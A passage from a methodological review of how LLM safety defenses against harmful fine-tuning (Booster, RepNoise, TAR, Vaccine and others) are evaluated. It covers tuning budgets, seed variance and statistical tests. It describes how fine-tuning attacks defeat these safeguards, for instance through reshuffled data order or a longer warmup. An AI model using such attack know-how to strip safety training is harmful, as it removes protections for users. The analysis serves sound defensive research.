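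| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Utility | Gemma-3-4B: attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 60.58 | 82.96 | 48.85 | 84.42 |
| Safe LoRA, threshold 0.5 | 62.12 | 80.89 | 4.04 | 85.06 |
| SaLoRA, default | 40.58 | 81.59 | 54.62 | 85.00 |
| RESTA, scale 0.5 | 5.19 | 66.47 | 6.54 | 63.57 |
| CSULoRA | 1.73 | 79.20 | 1.35 | 85.78 |

Safe LoRA fails completely on Llama but comes close to CSULoRA on Gemma, with the same threshold of 0.5 on both. The threshold decides how many parts of the model Safe LoRA corrects. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also looked at 0.35, a value from some earlier configurations, and found that it corrected very few parts and gave almost the same result as no defense. A value above 0.5 would correct more parts and was the obvious next one to try, but the paper reports no such run. The 62.12 may therefore be mostly due to the choice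 of threshold.

RESTA, by contrast, blocks most attacks, but its utility falls below that of the original chat models, which score 73.57 and 76.50. A smaller scale would probably restore some utility but reduce safety somewhat. The default scale is only one point on this trade-off, and nobody chose it for these two models.

A decent argument for using defaults anyway is that many practitioners will never tune a defense and want to know how it performs out of the box. A method that needs no tuning has a real advantage for them, and CSULoRA is presented as such a method. It still contains fixed numbers, such as a smoothing constant of 0.05 and a rule that keeps 95% of the energy when estimating the safety directions. If these numbers or the shrinking formula were adjusted while watching results on Llama and Gemma, then the method was tuned during its design, and a count of its adjustable settings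 would not include that tuning. Tests on other models, with the formula unchanged, would address this concern.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their baselines at fixed settings in the GuardSpace experiments. All the baselines use LoRA adaptors of rank 8, while GuardSpace uses rank 128, and the team varied the rank only for GuardSpace. The higher rank may explain some of GuardSpace's advantage in accuracy on GSM8K (28.0%, against 23.8% for plain LoRA). The team also tried four sources of harmful prompts for the part of GuardSpace that restricts training, and their default is the source with the lowest harmful score. That choice matters less, because GuardSpace beat the next-best method with all four.

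### The missing row

The main text of the GuardSpace paper lists SaLoRA among the baselines, but the results tables have no row for it. According to an appendix, the team tried to reproduce SaLoRA but left it out because its results were consistently below those of every other baseline.

Fairness may well have been the motive for leaving out SaLoRA, since a bad score from a doubtful reproduction could make the method look worse than it is. Leaving out a weak rival also doesn't raise GuardSpace's rank. But plain LoRA is one of the listed baselines, so "below every other baseline" would mean that SaLoRA did worse than no defense. A result that bad suggests a bug or an unsuitable setting, and the tables can't rule out that a working version of SaLoRA would beat GuardSpace. If SaLoRA really does fail in this setting, that would be a useful finding, but nobody can cite it because the result was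 left out.

The *CSULoRA* results make both readings plausible. With the same default settings, SaLoRA cuts attack success by a third on Llama but leaves Gemma slightly less safe than it is with no defense.

Zhang and colleagues could have reported the poor scores with a warning and the settings they used. Better still, they could have first run their version of SaLoRA in its original experiment. If it had matched the published result, the poor scores in the new setting would have been worth reporting without the warning.

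### Equal budgets

Other fields of machine learning ran into this problem earlier. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) tuned several language-model designs with the same automatic search and found that a well-tuned LSTM, an older design, beat newer ones that were supposedly better. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) ran a similar comparison of image generators in *Are GANs Created Equal?* and found that most reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts.

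An equal budget still leaves open how large the budget should be, and the ranking can depend on that. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, therefore plotted the best result against the number of trials. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that papers report the expected best validation score for each possible budget, which a team can estimate from trials it has already run. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the original estimate was biased and derived an unbiased one. For n recorded scores sorted from lowest to highest, x₁ to xₙ, the expected lowest of k different trials is

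Σᵢ xᵢ · C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Huang and colleagues published enough trials to try this on Booster. Leaving out the two settings that switch the method off, there are 11 scores:

| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best HS, Booster | 36.6 | 18.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

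Extra tuning doesn't explain Booster's lead over Lisa and Vaccine on SST2. With four trials, the number Lisa got, Booster would be expected to reach 7.7, against Lisa's 23.7. With Vaccine's five trials, it would be expected to reach 6.2, against 28.3. RepNoise, however, apparently got one trial and scored 32.1, while a single Booster setting picked at random from the list averages 36.6, which is worse than no defense. That average understates Booster's performance, since the list includes extreme values that would not be sensible first choices. The four- and five-trial figures slightly overstate it, because they come from the test prompts. Even so, the comparison with RepNoise is the only one of the three that a proper search could change.

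It also matters whether a team measures the tuning budget in trials or hours. Lisa acts only during fine-tuning, so each new setting can reuse the same aligned model and takes six minutes. In the 25 hours that Booster's sweeps took, a team could try about 250 settings of Lisa. Matching trials rather than hours therefore favors slower methods, so a paper should report both. The search also has to cover sensible values, and the implementation has to be correct. Nine trials of RepNoise would achieve little if they all kept β at 0.001 or if the team had attached β to the wrong term.

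## How far does a result move when the same experiment is run again?

Trying several settings helps partly because some runs score higher by chance. The size of this effect depends on how much a score changes when a team reruns an experiment unchanged. A team from Princeton and Google measured this variation for RepNoise and one other defense, and the Booster paper's tables contain a few accidental repeats.

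### What differs between two runs

A harmful score comes at the end of a chain of steps, and chance can enter at almost every one:

- Alignment training. The seed sets the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the alignment data, so two runs of Vaccine or Booster produce two different aligned models.
- The choice of harmful examples. An attack with p = 0.1 and n = 1,000 uses 100 harmful pairs from a much larger collection, and another draw would contain different ones.
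- The order of the user data. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one left, so the same examples in another order lead to a different model.
- Hardware. Graphics cards add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order of addition. These differences can grow over thousands of updates, so a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same model on another card.
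- Decoding. With greedy decoding, the model always writes the likeliest next word, and its answers stay the same. With sampling, it draws each word at random from the likely ones.

(The choice of test prompts adds an error of its own, which the next section covers.)

Small differences early in the chain can change the result a lot because of where the attack stops. In Huang and colleagues' SST2 experiments, the undefended model's harmful score is 13.6 at 500 examples, 33.7 at 1,000, 63.9 at 1,500 and 74.0 at 2,000. The default of 1,000 is on the steep part of the curve, where each extra example adds about 0.05 points. A run that happened to learn as much from 1,000 examples as it normally would from 1,050 would score about 2.5 points higher. Beyond 2,000 examples, where the curve is nearly flat, the same variation would barely change the score.

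### Five reruns of RepNoise

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the main RepNoise experiment as exactly as they could. They ran the RepNoise paper's six attacks on the checkpoint that Rosati and colleagues had released, using the original code, data and settings. They scored the answers with the original classifier.

The original program fed the harmful examples to the model in a fixed order and used greedy decoding, so nothing in it was random. When Qi and his co-authors ran it that way, they got the published scores. They then shuffled the examples into a new order for each run and ran every attack five times with different seeds.

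The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, but at learning rates of 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵ the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended chat model. Rosati and colleagues had reported scores between 0.10 and 0.13 for RepNoise at those rates, and a little over 0.7 for the undefended model. Changing only the order of the examples sometimes moved the score across most of that gap.

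This also affects the comparison with Vaccine. In the RepNoise paper, Vaccine failed under the same four attacks and looked far worse than RepNoise. With an unlucky data order, the two would have scored about the same. RepNoise may still be better on average, since its published scores were also within the range, but a single run per attack cannot show how often it fails.

The reruns probably understate the total variation, because they all attacked the same saved model. Training RepNoise again from scratch adds random variation from the alignment stage.

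### Why perfect repeatability isn't enough

Let H(s) be the harmful score when the random choices are s. A program with a fixed data order and greedy decoding always makes the same choices, s₀, so a hundred runs give H(s₀) a hundred times. Those runs don't show whether the variance of H(s) over all the data orders that could have occurred is small or large.

Rerunning the code and getting the same number is good evidence that the published number isn't a typo and that the code is the right version, but it is no evidence that the defense works in general. The Booster paper's reproducibility statement covers the code, data, baselines and hyperparameters. A reader could use all of these to reproduce the published 8.3 without learning whether another seed would give 4 or 14.

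How much the variation matters depends on who is attacking. Suppose an attack breaks a defense with probability q on any one run. An attacker who has the model's weights can run it k times and keep the worst result, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If each run of the attack has a probability q = 0.2 of breaking the defense, a paper that runs it once has an 80% chance of finding that the defense holds. An attacker who runs it ten times will succeed at least once with probability 0.89. Repeating the attack also takes little compute. Qi and colleagues estimate that one attack with 10,000 examples takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which should take minutes on the single H100 graphics card they used.

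They therefore recommend reporting the worst score over several seeds. That is the right measure for a defense meant to protect downloadable weights, as RepNoise is. The average is more useful to a fine-tuning provider, which trains one model per upload and wants to know how many unsafe answers to expect across all its customers. However, a determined customer could upload the same file several times. The worst score also gets worse as the number of runs grows, so it means little unless the paper says how many runs there were.

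Five runs are a small sample. If a defense survives all five, the probability q that a single run breaks it could still be as high as 0.45 at the 95% confidence level, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. The defense would have to survive 20 out of 20 runs to lower that limit to 0.14.

### The same problem in TAR

The other defense in the study was Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), from Tamirisa and colleagues (2024). Like Booster, it simulates harmful training during alignment and teaches the model to resist it. Qi and colleagues tested a version built to remove knowledge about biological weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured that knowledge with 1,273 multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score about 25% and the undefended model scored 71%.

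Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of the attacks failed completely and a third recovered an accuracy of about 45%. Over five seeds, the published figures were within the range of results, but the best run of each attack reached more than 60% accuracy. An attacker would have needed only a few tries to recover most of what the defense was meant to remove.

The TAR code, unlike the RepNoise code, was set to shuffle the data. But Qi and his co-authors found that a helper library, which spreads the data over several graphics cards, could restore the original order or replace the user's seed with its own, without warning. They avoided this by shuffling the dataset before passing it to the library. A team that didn't notice the problem could run three seeds and get nearly identical scores, which would make the defense look very stable. Scores that agree to the last digit across seeds are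 a reason to check the data loader.

TAR's results seem to vary because an unstable start makes some attacks fail. In the first few updates of an attack, the gradients are extremely large and the loss jumps. The team suspects that these oversized steps damage the model so badly that the attack sometimes never recovers. To test this, they started with a very small learning rate, raised it over 100 updates instead of 30, and then lowered it gradually. The jump largely disappeared, and the attack succeeded consistently. A different data order can also avoid the unstable start.

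Scoring can also be fragile. Many language models expect an invisible marker at the beginning of a text, and some test programs add it while others don't. The table shows accuracies without and with the marker:

| Model and test | Without marker | With marker |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, weapons knowledge | 71.1 | 73.2 |
| TAR (first version), weapons knowledge | 24.0 | 39.8 |
| Undefended, reasoning problems | 54.9 | 56.1 |
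| TAR (second version), reasoning problems | 24.9 | 0.2 |
| Undefended, programming tasks | 54.7 | 54.5 |
| TAR (second version), programming tasks | 21.1 | 0.0 |

The marker barely affects the undefended model but changes the defended models a great deal. A defended model may therefore be unstable on a test where the baseline is stable. Someone who re-evaluated the first version of TAR with another test program could reasonably conclude that the defense had removed much less knowledge than its designers found.

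### Changing the training program

Qi and colleagues then ran the RepNoise attacks again in their own code, built on Hugging Face's standard fine-tuning trainer, with the same checkpoint, data, learning rates and number of epochs. The attacks broke RepNoise more reliably than before, and over five seeds the defended model was about as vulnerable as the undefended one.

The training library was not the only change that could explain this difference, although the main text of the paper comes close to treating it as the sole cause. The appendix lists two others. The team sampled the answers with some randomness, where the original program used greedy decoding. They also corrected how the program computed its loss. The original attack trained the model to predict every token in the input, including the question and the padding, which is meaningless filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally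 long, while the new one trained it only on the answers.

The padding could matter more than the library. When part of each update trains the model to predict padding, the attack has less effect on how the model answers harmful questions, so the original test may have been weaker than its learning rate and number of examples suggest. Changing the loss, the library and the decoding one at a time would separate their effects, but the paper doesn't include those runs. For TAR, the team matched the original setting by computing the loss on all tokens except padding. The Hugging Face trainer also gave steadier and generally more successful attacks there, which makes it more likely that the trainer itself has some effect.

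The team also found that 75.3% of the original test questions appeared in the data used to train and attack RepNoise. They built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions with no overlap. With their own program, RepNoise still did no better than the undefended model, so the overlap can't explain the failure.

These results may help explain why RepNoise scored 32.1 in the Booster experiments, barely better than no defense. The Georgia Tech group's code also builds on Hugging Face's trainer. If an attack with that trainer breaks the official RepNoise checkpoint, RepNoise could have scored this low even if it was reimplemented correctly. The starting model and the 20 passes of training are other plausible causes.

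### "Corner attack cases"

The Booster paper responds to these findings in its review of related work. It acknowledges that RepNoise and TAR "fail in some corner attack cases" but argues that research on alignment-stage defenses should continue, even though these defenses may face more unpredictable and sophisticated attacks.

The description is hard to reconcile with the RepNoise reruns. A corner case is normally an unusual input that designers could reasonably miss. The reruns used the designers' own attacks, at learning rates from their main results, and changed only one thing, which was to shuffle the data. Nearly every training program shuffles by default, so the fixed order was the unusual condition.

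The phrase fits some of the other failures better. Qi and colleagues also designed new attacks, and someone who only uploads data can't choose the warmup schedule or the training library. Huang and colleagues have that kind of user in mind, so a defense that fails under an unusual schedule might still serve their purpose. Data order is different because, although a provider could fix the seed, every customer brings a new dataset, and an order that was lucky for one wouldn't predict the result for the next.

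The published version of the paper does not include a run of Booster with five seeds, which would have been a natural reply given how closely Booster resembles TAR.

### Repeats hidden in Booster's tables

Some experiments appear in more than one table, so the paper contains some repeats, though they seem unintentional. The preprint and the published ICLR version have the same values in all of these cells, so none of the discrepancies between tables is a draft error that the team later fixed.

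Two groups of them have already come up, the runs in which Booster reduces to SFT and the two scores for its default setting. Both groups use SST2 with Llama2-7B:

| What should be the same | Where the value appears | HS | FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | main comparison | 33.7 | 93.12 |
| SFT | Booster with α = 0 | 31.8 | 93.35 |
| SFT | Booster with λ = 0 | 27.0 | 92.66 |
| Booster, default | main comparison | 8.3 | 93.23 |
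| Booster, default | 5,000 harmful examples in alignment | 4.0 | 93.46 |

The accuracies agree to within six sentences out of 872, but the harmful scores vary more. Two of the three SFT values are lower than RepNoise's 32.1, and one is lower than Vaccine's 28.3. If Huang and colleagues had used 27.0 as their baseline, both defenses would have seemed to make the model slightly more harmful. Booster's lead holds with either of its scores, since 4.0 and 8.3 are both far below Lisa's 23.7.

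Three values are too few to estimate the true spread well. Their standard deviation is about 3.5 points, but if the errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.8 to 22 points. The Booster pair differs by 4.3 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the two groups roughly agree.

These may also not be exact repeats. With λ = 0, the program may still draw batches of harmful data that it never uses. That would change the random numbers that follow, and hence the order of the alignment data, which is equivalent to using a new seed. With α = 0, the two harmful gradients cancel only if the model behaves identically on both passes. If the training uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass, a random remainder is left and is multiplied by λ = 5. The 4.0 may come from a set of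 experiments with some other setting that the paper doesn't mention. Every run in that set with at least 50 harmful examples scores between 2.3 and 5.1, all below 8.3.

The GSM8K results contain a stranger repeat. One table compares the methods on four user tasks, and its GSM8K column ought to use the default p = 0.1. But the values for SFT and RepNoise in that column are exactly the ones that a later table gives for p = 0.05. At p = 0.1, the later table has 23.2 for SFT, not 14.8. The column almost certainly shows p = 0.05 under the wrong label, and that makes it possible to compare all five methods:

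| Method | HS, table of user tasks | HS, table of harmful ratios (p = 0.05) | FA, table of user tasks | FA, table of harmful ratios (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.8 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| RepNoise | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Lisa | 5.1 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| Vaccine | 3.7 | 4.5 | 15.3 | 13.9 |
| Booster | 6.4 | 7.7 | 17.1 | 18.9 |

The five methods are in the same order in both columns of harmful scores, and no score changes by more than 1.3 points. Treating the three changed pairs as reruns gives a standard deviation of about 0.6, much less than on SST2, though scores this close to zero have less room to vary.

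However, they may not be reruns. Repeating the experiment with a new seed should have changed the results for all five methods, but only three changed. Those three are the group's own methods, and they are also the ones for which the paper describes a parameter search. Huang and colleagues may have adjusted those parameters between the two tables, or rerun only their own methods after updating the code. The unchanged values could be copied from the old results, or they could come from a deterministic program that gave the same answer twice. We can't tell which from the table alone.

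The accidental repeats show that results from experiments with the same description can differ by several points in this paper. We can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from the seed, or how much random variation comes from alignment and how much from fine-tuning. They are also a poor guide to how much the other baselines' results vary on SST2, because the paper gives only one value each for Vaccine, Lisa and RepNoise at the default setting.

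### Who reports more than one run?

The number of runs behind a reported result varies a good deal across papers from 2025 and 2026. When a paper doesn't state how many runs it used, readers can often infer this from the reported percentage, because one run on m prompts can only produce multiples of 100/m.

| Work | Evidence of repeated runs |
|---|---|
| Booster (ICLR 2025) | no error bars; scores fit one run on 1,000 prompts |
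| GuardSpace (2025) | GSM8K harmful scores fit one run on 250 prompts |
| Pham and colleagues (2025) | repeated random draws of safety examples, with their spread |
| Qi and colleagues (ICLR 2025) | five runs, with the lowest and highest score or a 95% interval |
| *CSULoRA* (2026) | attack success rates fit one run on 520 prompts |
| *Antibody* (2026) | averages over three seeds, except for AlpacaEval |
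| *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) | two runs of one configuration without a fixed seed |

The strongest evidence on variation between runs comes from a study designed to test other people's defenses. Among the papers that propose a defense, *Antibody* handles random seeds most carefully.

The GuardSpace results are hard to interpret without repeated runs. On GSM8K, the undefended model's score (lower is safer) drops from 56.0 when 10% of the data is harmful (p = 0.1) to 34.0 at p = 0.15, then climbs to 60.0 at p = 0.2. Adding harmful data is unlikely to make a model 22 points safer, so one of the runs was probably unusual, but readers can't tell which from the table. This also affects comparisons with other methods, since SafeInstr's 37.2 at p = 0.15 is worse than no defense only because the undefended score is so low there.

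An average over three seeds would have helped if the paper had also reported the three scores or their spread. A defense like RepNoise, which sometimes holds and sometimes fails completely, could average 0.4 without scoring 0.4 in any run. With so few runs, printing every score takes no more space.

### What five seeds would cost

Compute is the usual reason for running everything once. In this line of research it isn't a very good one, as the timings published by Huang and colleagues make clear. These are hours of training for the default experiment, without the time for generating and scoring answers:

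| Method | One run | Five complete runs | One alignment, five fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.64 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Lisa | 0.64 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Vaccine | 1.15 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Booster | 1.95 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| RepNoise | 2.78 | 13.9 | 3.2 |
| All five | 7.2 | 35.8 | 9.2 |

Four more runs of every method would take about 29 hours, slightly more than the 25 hours spent searching for Booster's parameters. Each aligned model can be reused for every attack, so running the whole set of Llama2-7B comparisons with five seeds, including all the harmful ratios, dataset sizes and user tasks, would take roughly 93 hours, or four days, if fine-tuning time grows in proportion to the number of training examples seen. One graphics card would probably be enough, since the memory figures published beside the timings are at most 72 GB.

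The last column of the table looks like a bargain, but it leaves out part of the luck. Suppose alignment contributes a variance of σ_A² to the harmful score and fine-tuning contributes σ_T². If a team aligns A models and fine-tunes each of them T times, the variance of the average is

σ_A² / A + σ_T² / (A × T).

With one aligned model, A = 1, and repeating the attack does not reduce the first term. For Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster, which act in the alignment stage, this is the most important term for readers to know. As a reasonable compromise, a small team can align three models and fine-tune each one twice, which takes about 6.2 hours for Booster and gives a rough estimate of both variances.

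Five complete runs of each method would let the default comparison detect smaller differences. If every method had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the difference between single runs of two methods would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. Chance alone would then often produce gaps of 5 points and occasionally gaps of 10. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 2.2 points. Booster's 15.4-point lead over Lisa would be convincing even from single runs. Vaccine's 5.4-point lead over SFT would be unconvincing from single runs but fairly convincing from five-run averages, and RepNoise's 1.6-point lead would need about 40 runs of each method to be distinguished from chance.

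## Which differences can a test set of 1,000 prompts or fewer resolve?

Even if training produced the same model every time, its harmful score would depend on which prompts the researchers used. The 1,000 questions behind Booster's score of 8.3 are a sample of all the harmful questions someone might ask, and another 1,000 would have given a slightly different score. The size of this sampling error depends only on the score and the number of prompts, so readers can calculate it for most published tables.

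### The standard error of a harmful score

Suppose a model answers a share q of all possible harmful questions unsafely. Each test prompt then adds 1 to the count with probability q and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of q − q² = q(1 − q). Averaging over N independent prompts divides the variance by N, so the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

SE = √(q(1 − q) / N).

Nobody knows the true q, so researchers use the measured rate instead. For Booster's 8.3 on 1,000 prompts, this gives 0.9 points, and for the SFT baseline's 33.7 it gives 1.5. When two models A and B are compared, their variances add:

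SE of the difference = √(q_A(1 − q_A)/N + q_B(1 − q_B)/N).

For Booster and SFT, that is 1.7 points. Researchers conventionally call a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens about 5% of the time when two models are equally safe. The table applies the formula to scores from the Booster paper at p = 0.1.

| Comparison | Scores | Gap | SE of the gap | Gap in SEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
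| SFT and Booster, SST2 | 33.7, 8.3 | 25.4 | 1.7 | 14.7 |
| Lisa and Booster, SST2 | 23.7, 8.3 | 15.4 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| SFT and Vaccine, SST2 | 33.7, 28.3 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Vaccine and Lisa, SST2 | 28.3, 23.7 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| RepNoise and Vaccine, SST2 | 32.1, 28.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| SFT and RepNoise, SST2 | 33.7, 32.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Lisa and Booster, GSM8K | 10.0, 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

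Booster's lead on SST2 is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. Vaccine's lead over RepNoise is borderline, and the difference between Booster and Lisa on GSM8K is too small to rank them.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out these established formulas for language models and recommends printing the standard error in brackets beside every score, but the Booster paper prints no standard errors.

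The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, which may not quite hold for *BeaverTails*. Its smaller release has 30,207 question-answer pairs but only 7,774 different questions. A team that draws 1,000 rows without removing duplicates will ask some questions twice, and a model with greedy decoding will give the same answer both times. Miller found that the correct standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage was three times what the simple formula gave. Repeated questions probably have a much smaller effect here, but they can only make the true error larger.

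### What smaller test sets can resolve

The next table gives the smallest gap between two models' scores that reaches 1.96 standard errors when both scores are near the value at the top of the column.

| Prompts | Scores near 5 | Near 10 | Near 30 | Near 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (GuardSpace, GSM8K) | 3.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 500 (Vaccine) | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| 699 (*Antibody*) | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
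| 1,000 (Booster) | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Halving the error requires four times as many prompts. The gaps in the table are a little too small for planning an experiment, because if the true gap equals the value in the table, the measured gap will fall below that value about half the time. An experiment will detect a true gap four times out of five if the gap is about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.7 points for scores near 30 on 1,000 prompts.

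AlpacaEval has the smallest test set in the Booster paper. Huang and colleagues report using 122 samples and had ChatGPT judge how helpful the models' answers were. SFT scores 45.67, Booster 45.19, Vaccine 44.71, RepNoise 41.83 and Lisa 41.35. Treating these scores as proportions gives a standard error of about 6 points for the difference between two methods, which is larger than the 4.3-point gap between SFT and Lisa, the largest in the comparison.

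This estimate is approximate, and the number of instructions may not be 122. All five scores are multiples of 1/208 (45.67% is 95/208, for example), and none is a multiple of 1/122. Perhaps the team compared answers to 104 instructions and counted ties as half a win. Half points would make the variance smaller than q(1 − q), while fewer instructions would make the error larger. A one-point gap would not be meaningful under any plausible combination of instruction count and scoring method.

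The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which applies to large samples. The formula becomes unreliable when a test set is small or a score is close to zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, each of which takes a line or two of code.

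GuardSpace's harmful score of 1.2 on GSM8K apparently comes from three unsafe answers out of 250. The usual interval runs from −0.1% to 2.5%, although a rate below zero is impossible. The Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 3.5%. GuardSpace's scores at the other harmful ratios lie between 2.4 and 3.6, so the small rises and falls between ratios could easily be noise.

### Scoring both models on the same prompts

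The standard errors so far assume that the two models answered separate sets of prompts, but in most of these comparisons they presumably answered the same ones. Some prompts are more likely than others to draw an unsafe answer from any model, so a test set with many of them tends to raise both scores. This shared error cancels in the difference between the scores, and a paired test accounts for that.

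For safe-or-unsafe labels, the standard choice is McNemar's test. Let b be the number of prompts that only model A answers unsafely and c the number that only model B answers unsafely. Prompts on which the models agree don't help to separate them. If the models are equally safe, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, so b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c) and the test statistic is

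z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Take RepNoise, with 321 unsafe answers, and Vaccine, with 283. The difference b − c is 38, but b + c depends on how many prompts both models answered unsafely:

| Prompts both models answered unsafely | b + c | z |
|---|---|---|
| 91 (expected if the answers are unrelated) | 422 | 1.8 |
| 115 | 374 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 204 | 2.7 |
| 283 (all of Vaccine's) | 38 | 6.2 |

If the overlap is slightly greater than chance would give, the borderline result becomes significant, and the evidence for a difference could even be overwhelming. Readers can't tell how strong the evidence is, because the paper reports the two totals but not the overlap. The missing data for five methods and 1,000 prompts would be 5,000 zeros and ones, which fit in a file of a few kilobytes. The team must have had these labels to compute the scores.

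Readers without such a file can use a rule of thumb from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For RepNoise and Vaccine, the standard error of the difference would then be about 1.4 points, making their gap 2.6 standard errors. But Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, such as mathematics and programming problems, and the rule may not hold for harmful questions.

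Some differences are too small to resolve even with a paired test. On GSM8K, Lisa has 100 unsafe answers and Booster 95. In the case most favorable to finding a difference, Lisa fails on all 95 prompts that Booster fails on, plus five more. If the two defenses were equally safe, five disagreements would all go the same way one time in 16, or about 6%, so even then the result wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level.

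Researchers can also reduce the variance of a score without adding prompts by sampling several answers to each one. In Miller's example, where questions vary evenly in difficulty, going from one answer per question to four halves the variance. He advises against switching off randomness in the model's answers just to reduce noise. A model that answers a question unsafely 55% of the time would then do so every time, while another that does so 45% of the time never would. This can exaggerate the differences between questions and make the score depend more on which questions the team picked.

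### What more prompts can't fix

All these tests compare two saved models. A new training run would give a different model, with its own true rate of unsafe answers. If that rate varies between runs with standard deviation σ, the variance of a score from one run is approximately

Var(HS) = σ² + q(1 − q)/N.

Adding prompts shrinks the second term but not the first. An unlucky prompt affects only one answer, so such errors tend to cancel across 1,000 prompts, whereas an unlucky training run can make the model less safe on hundreds of prompts at once, and those errors don't cancel. Wang similarly distinguishes random choices made while generating answers, which affect each question separately, from training seeds, which don't.

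With R complete training runs, each scored on N new prompts, the variance of the average is

σ²/R + q(1 − q)/(R × N).

The near-repeats of the SFT baseline in the Booster paper suggest that σ is around 3.5 points on SST2. For two methods with scores near 30, the standard error of the difference would then be:

| Runs per method | Prompts per run | SE of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 6.4 |
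| 1 | 1,000 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.4 |

Increasing the test set from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 barely reduces the error. Five training runs tested on 1,000 prompts each need half as many answers as one run tested on 10,000 and give less than half the error, though they require more training.

With this σ, Booster's lead over SFT falls from 14.7 standard errors to 4.8, and its lead over Lisa from 9.6 to 3.0. Both leads remain convincing, but Vaccine's lead over SFT falls from 2.6 to 1.0. The estimate of σ is rough, but even at 1.8 points, the low end of its 95% interval, Vaccine's lead would be only 1.6 standard errors.

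A significant McNemar result from one run of each method is therefore evidence only that one saved model is safer than the other, and either the defense or the seed could be the reason. Wang ran paired comparisons on models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences appeared more often than they should between equally good models on one of his tests, and less often on another.

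### How often do equal defenses look unequal?

Suppose two defenses both have a true harmful score of 30, and a team scores each on 1,000 prompts. The difference between their counts has a standard deviation of √(2 × 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 20.5 answers. The chance of an exact tie is only about 2%, so a table will put one defense ahead of the other 98% of the time. The gap will often look substantial:

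| Gap between two equal defenses | Chance, from prompts alone | Chance, with σ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points or more | 34% | 72% |
| 5 points or more | 2% | 36% |
| 10 points or more | under 0.1% | 6% |

Comparing more methods widens the gap that chance alone produces between the best and worst scores. With five equally good methods, the expected gap is 2.3 times the standard deviation of a single score, which is 3.4 points from the choice of prompts alone and 8.8 points when run-to-run variation is included. Luck tends to inflate the top score in a table for the same reason that it inflates the best score among many hyperparameter settings.

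Comparing five methods with each other takes ten pairwise tests. If each test uses the 5% level, the chance that at least one pair looks significant is 29%, even if all five methods are equal. Across five independent columns of results, that chance rises to 81%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. For ten pairs, a gap must then exceed about 2.8 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as significant.

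Under this stricter limit, Booster's default experiment on SST2 still shows Booster ahead of all four other methods, and Lisa ahead of RepNoise and SFT. The differences within the other four pairs are too small to resolve, even before allowing for variation between runs. Of the four steps in the ranking from Booster down to SFT, only the one from Booster to Lisa can be resolved. A paired test might resolve some of the other three, but the labels it needs aren't available.

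Rankings in better-funded parts of the field have the same weakness. Chandrahas (*evalci*, 2026) reanalyzed a public ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. Mandujano Reyes (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the methods and questions. After testing it on six language models and 1,497 shared questions, he concludes that ranking claims need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

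Lack of software is no longer much of a reason to omit statistical tests. Chandrahas's free library computes a paired test and an interval from a table of per-question results. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes another set of public tools that support both paired and unpaired comparisons, and warns that rankings without standard errors can mislead.

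### Why averaging over harmful ratios helps less than it seems

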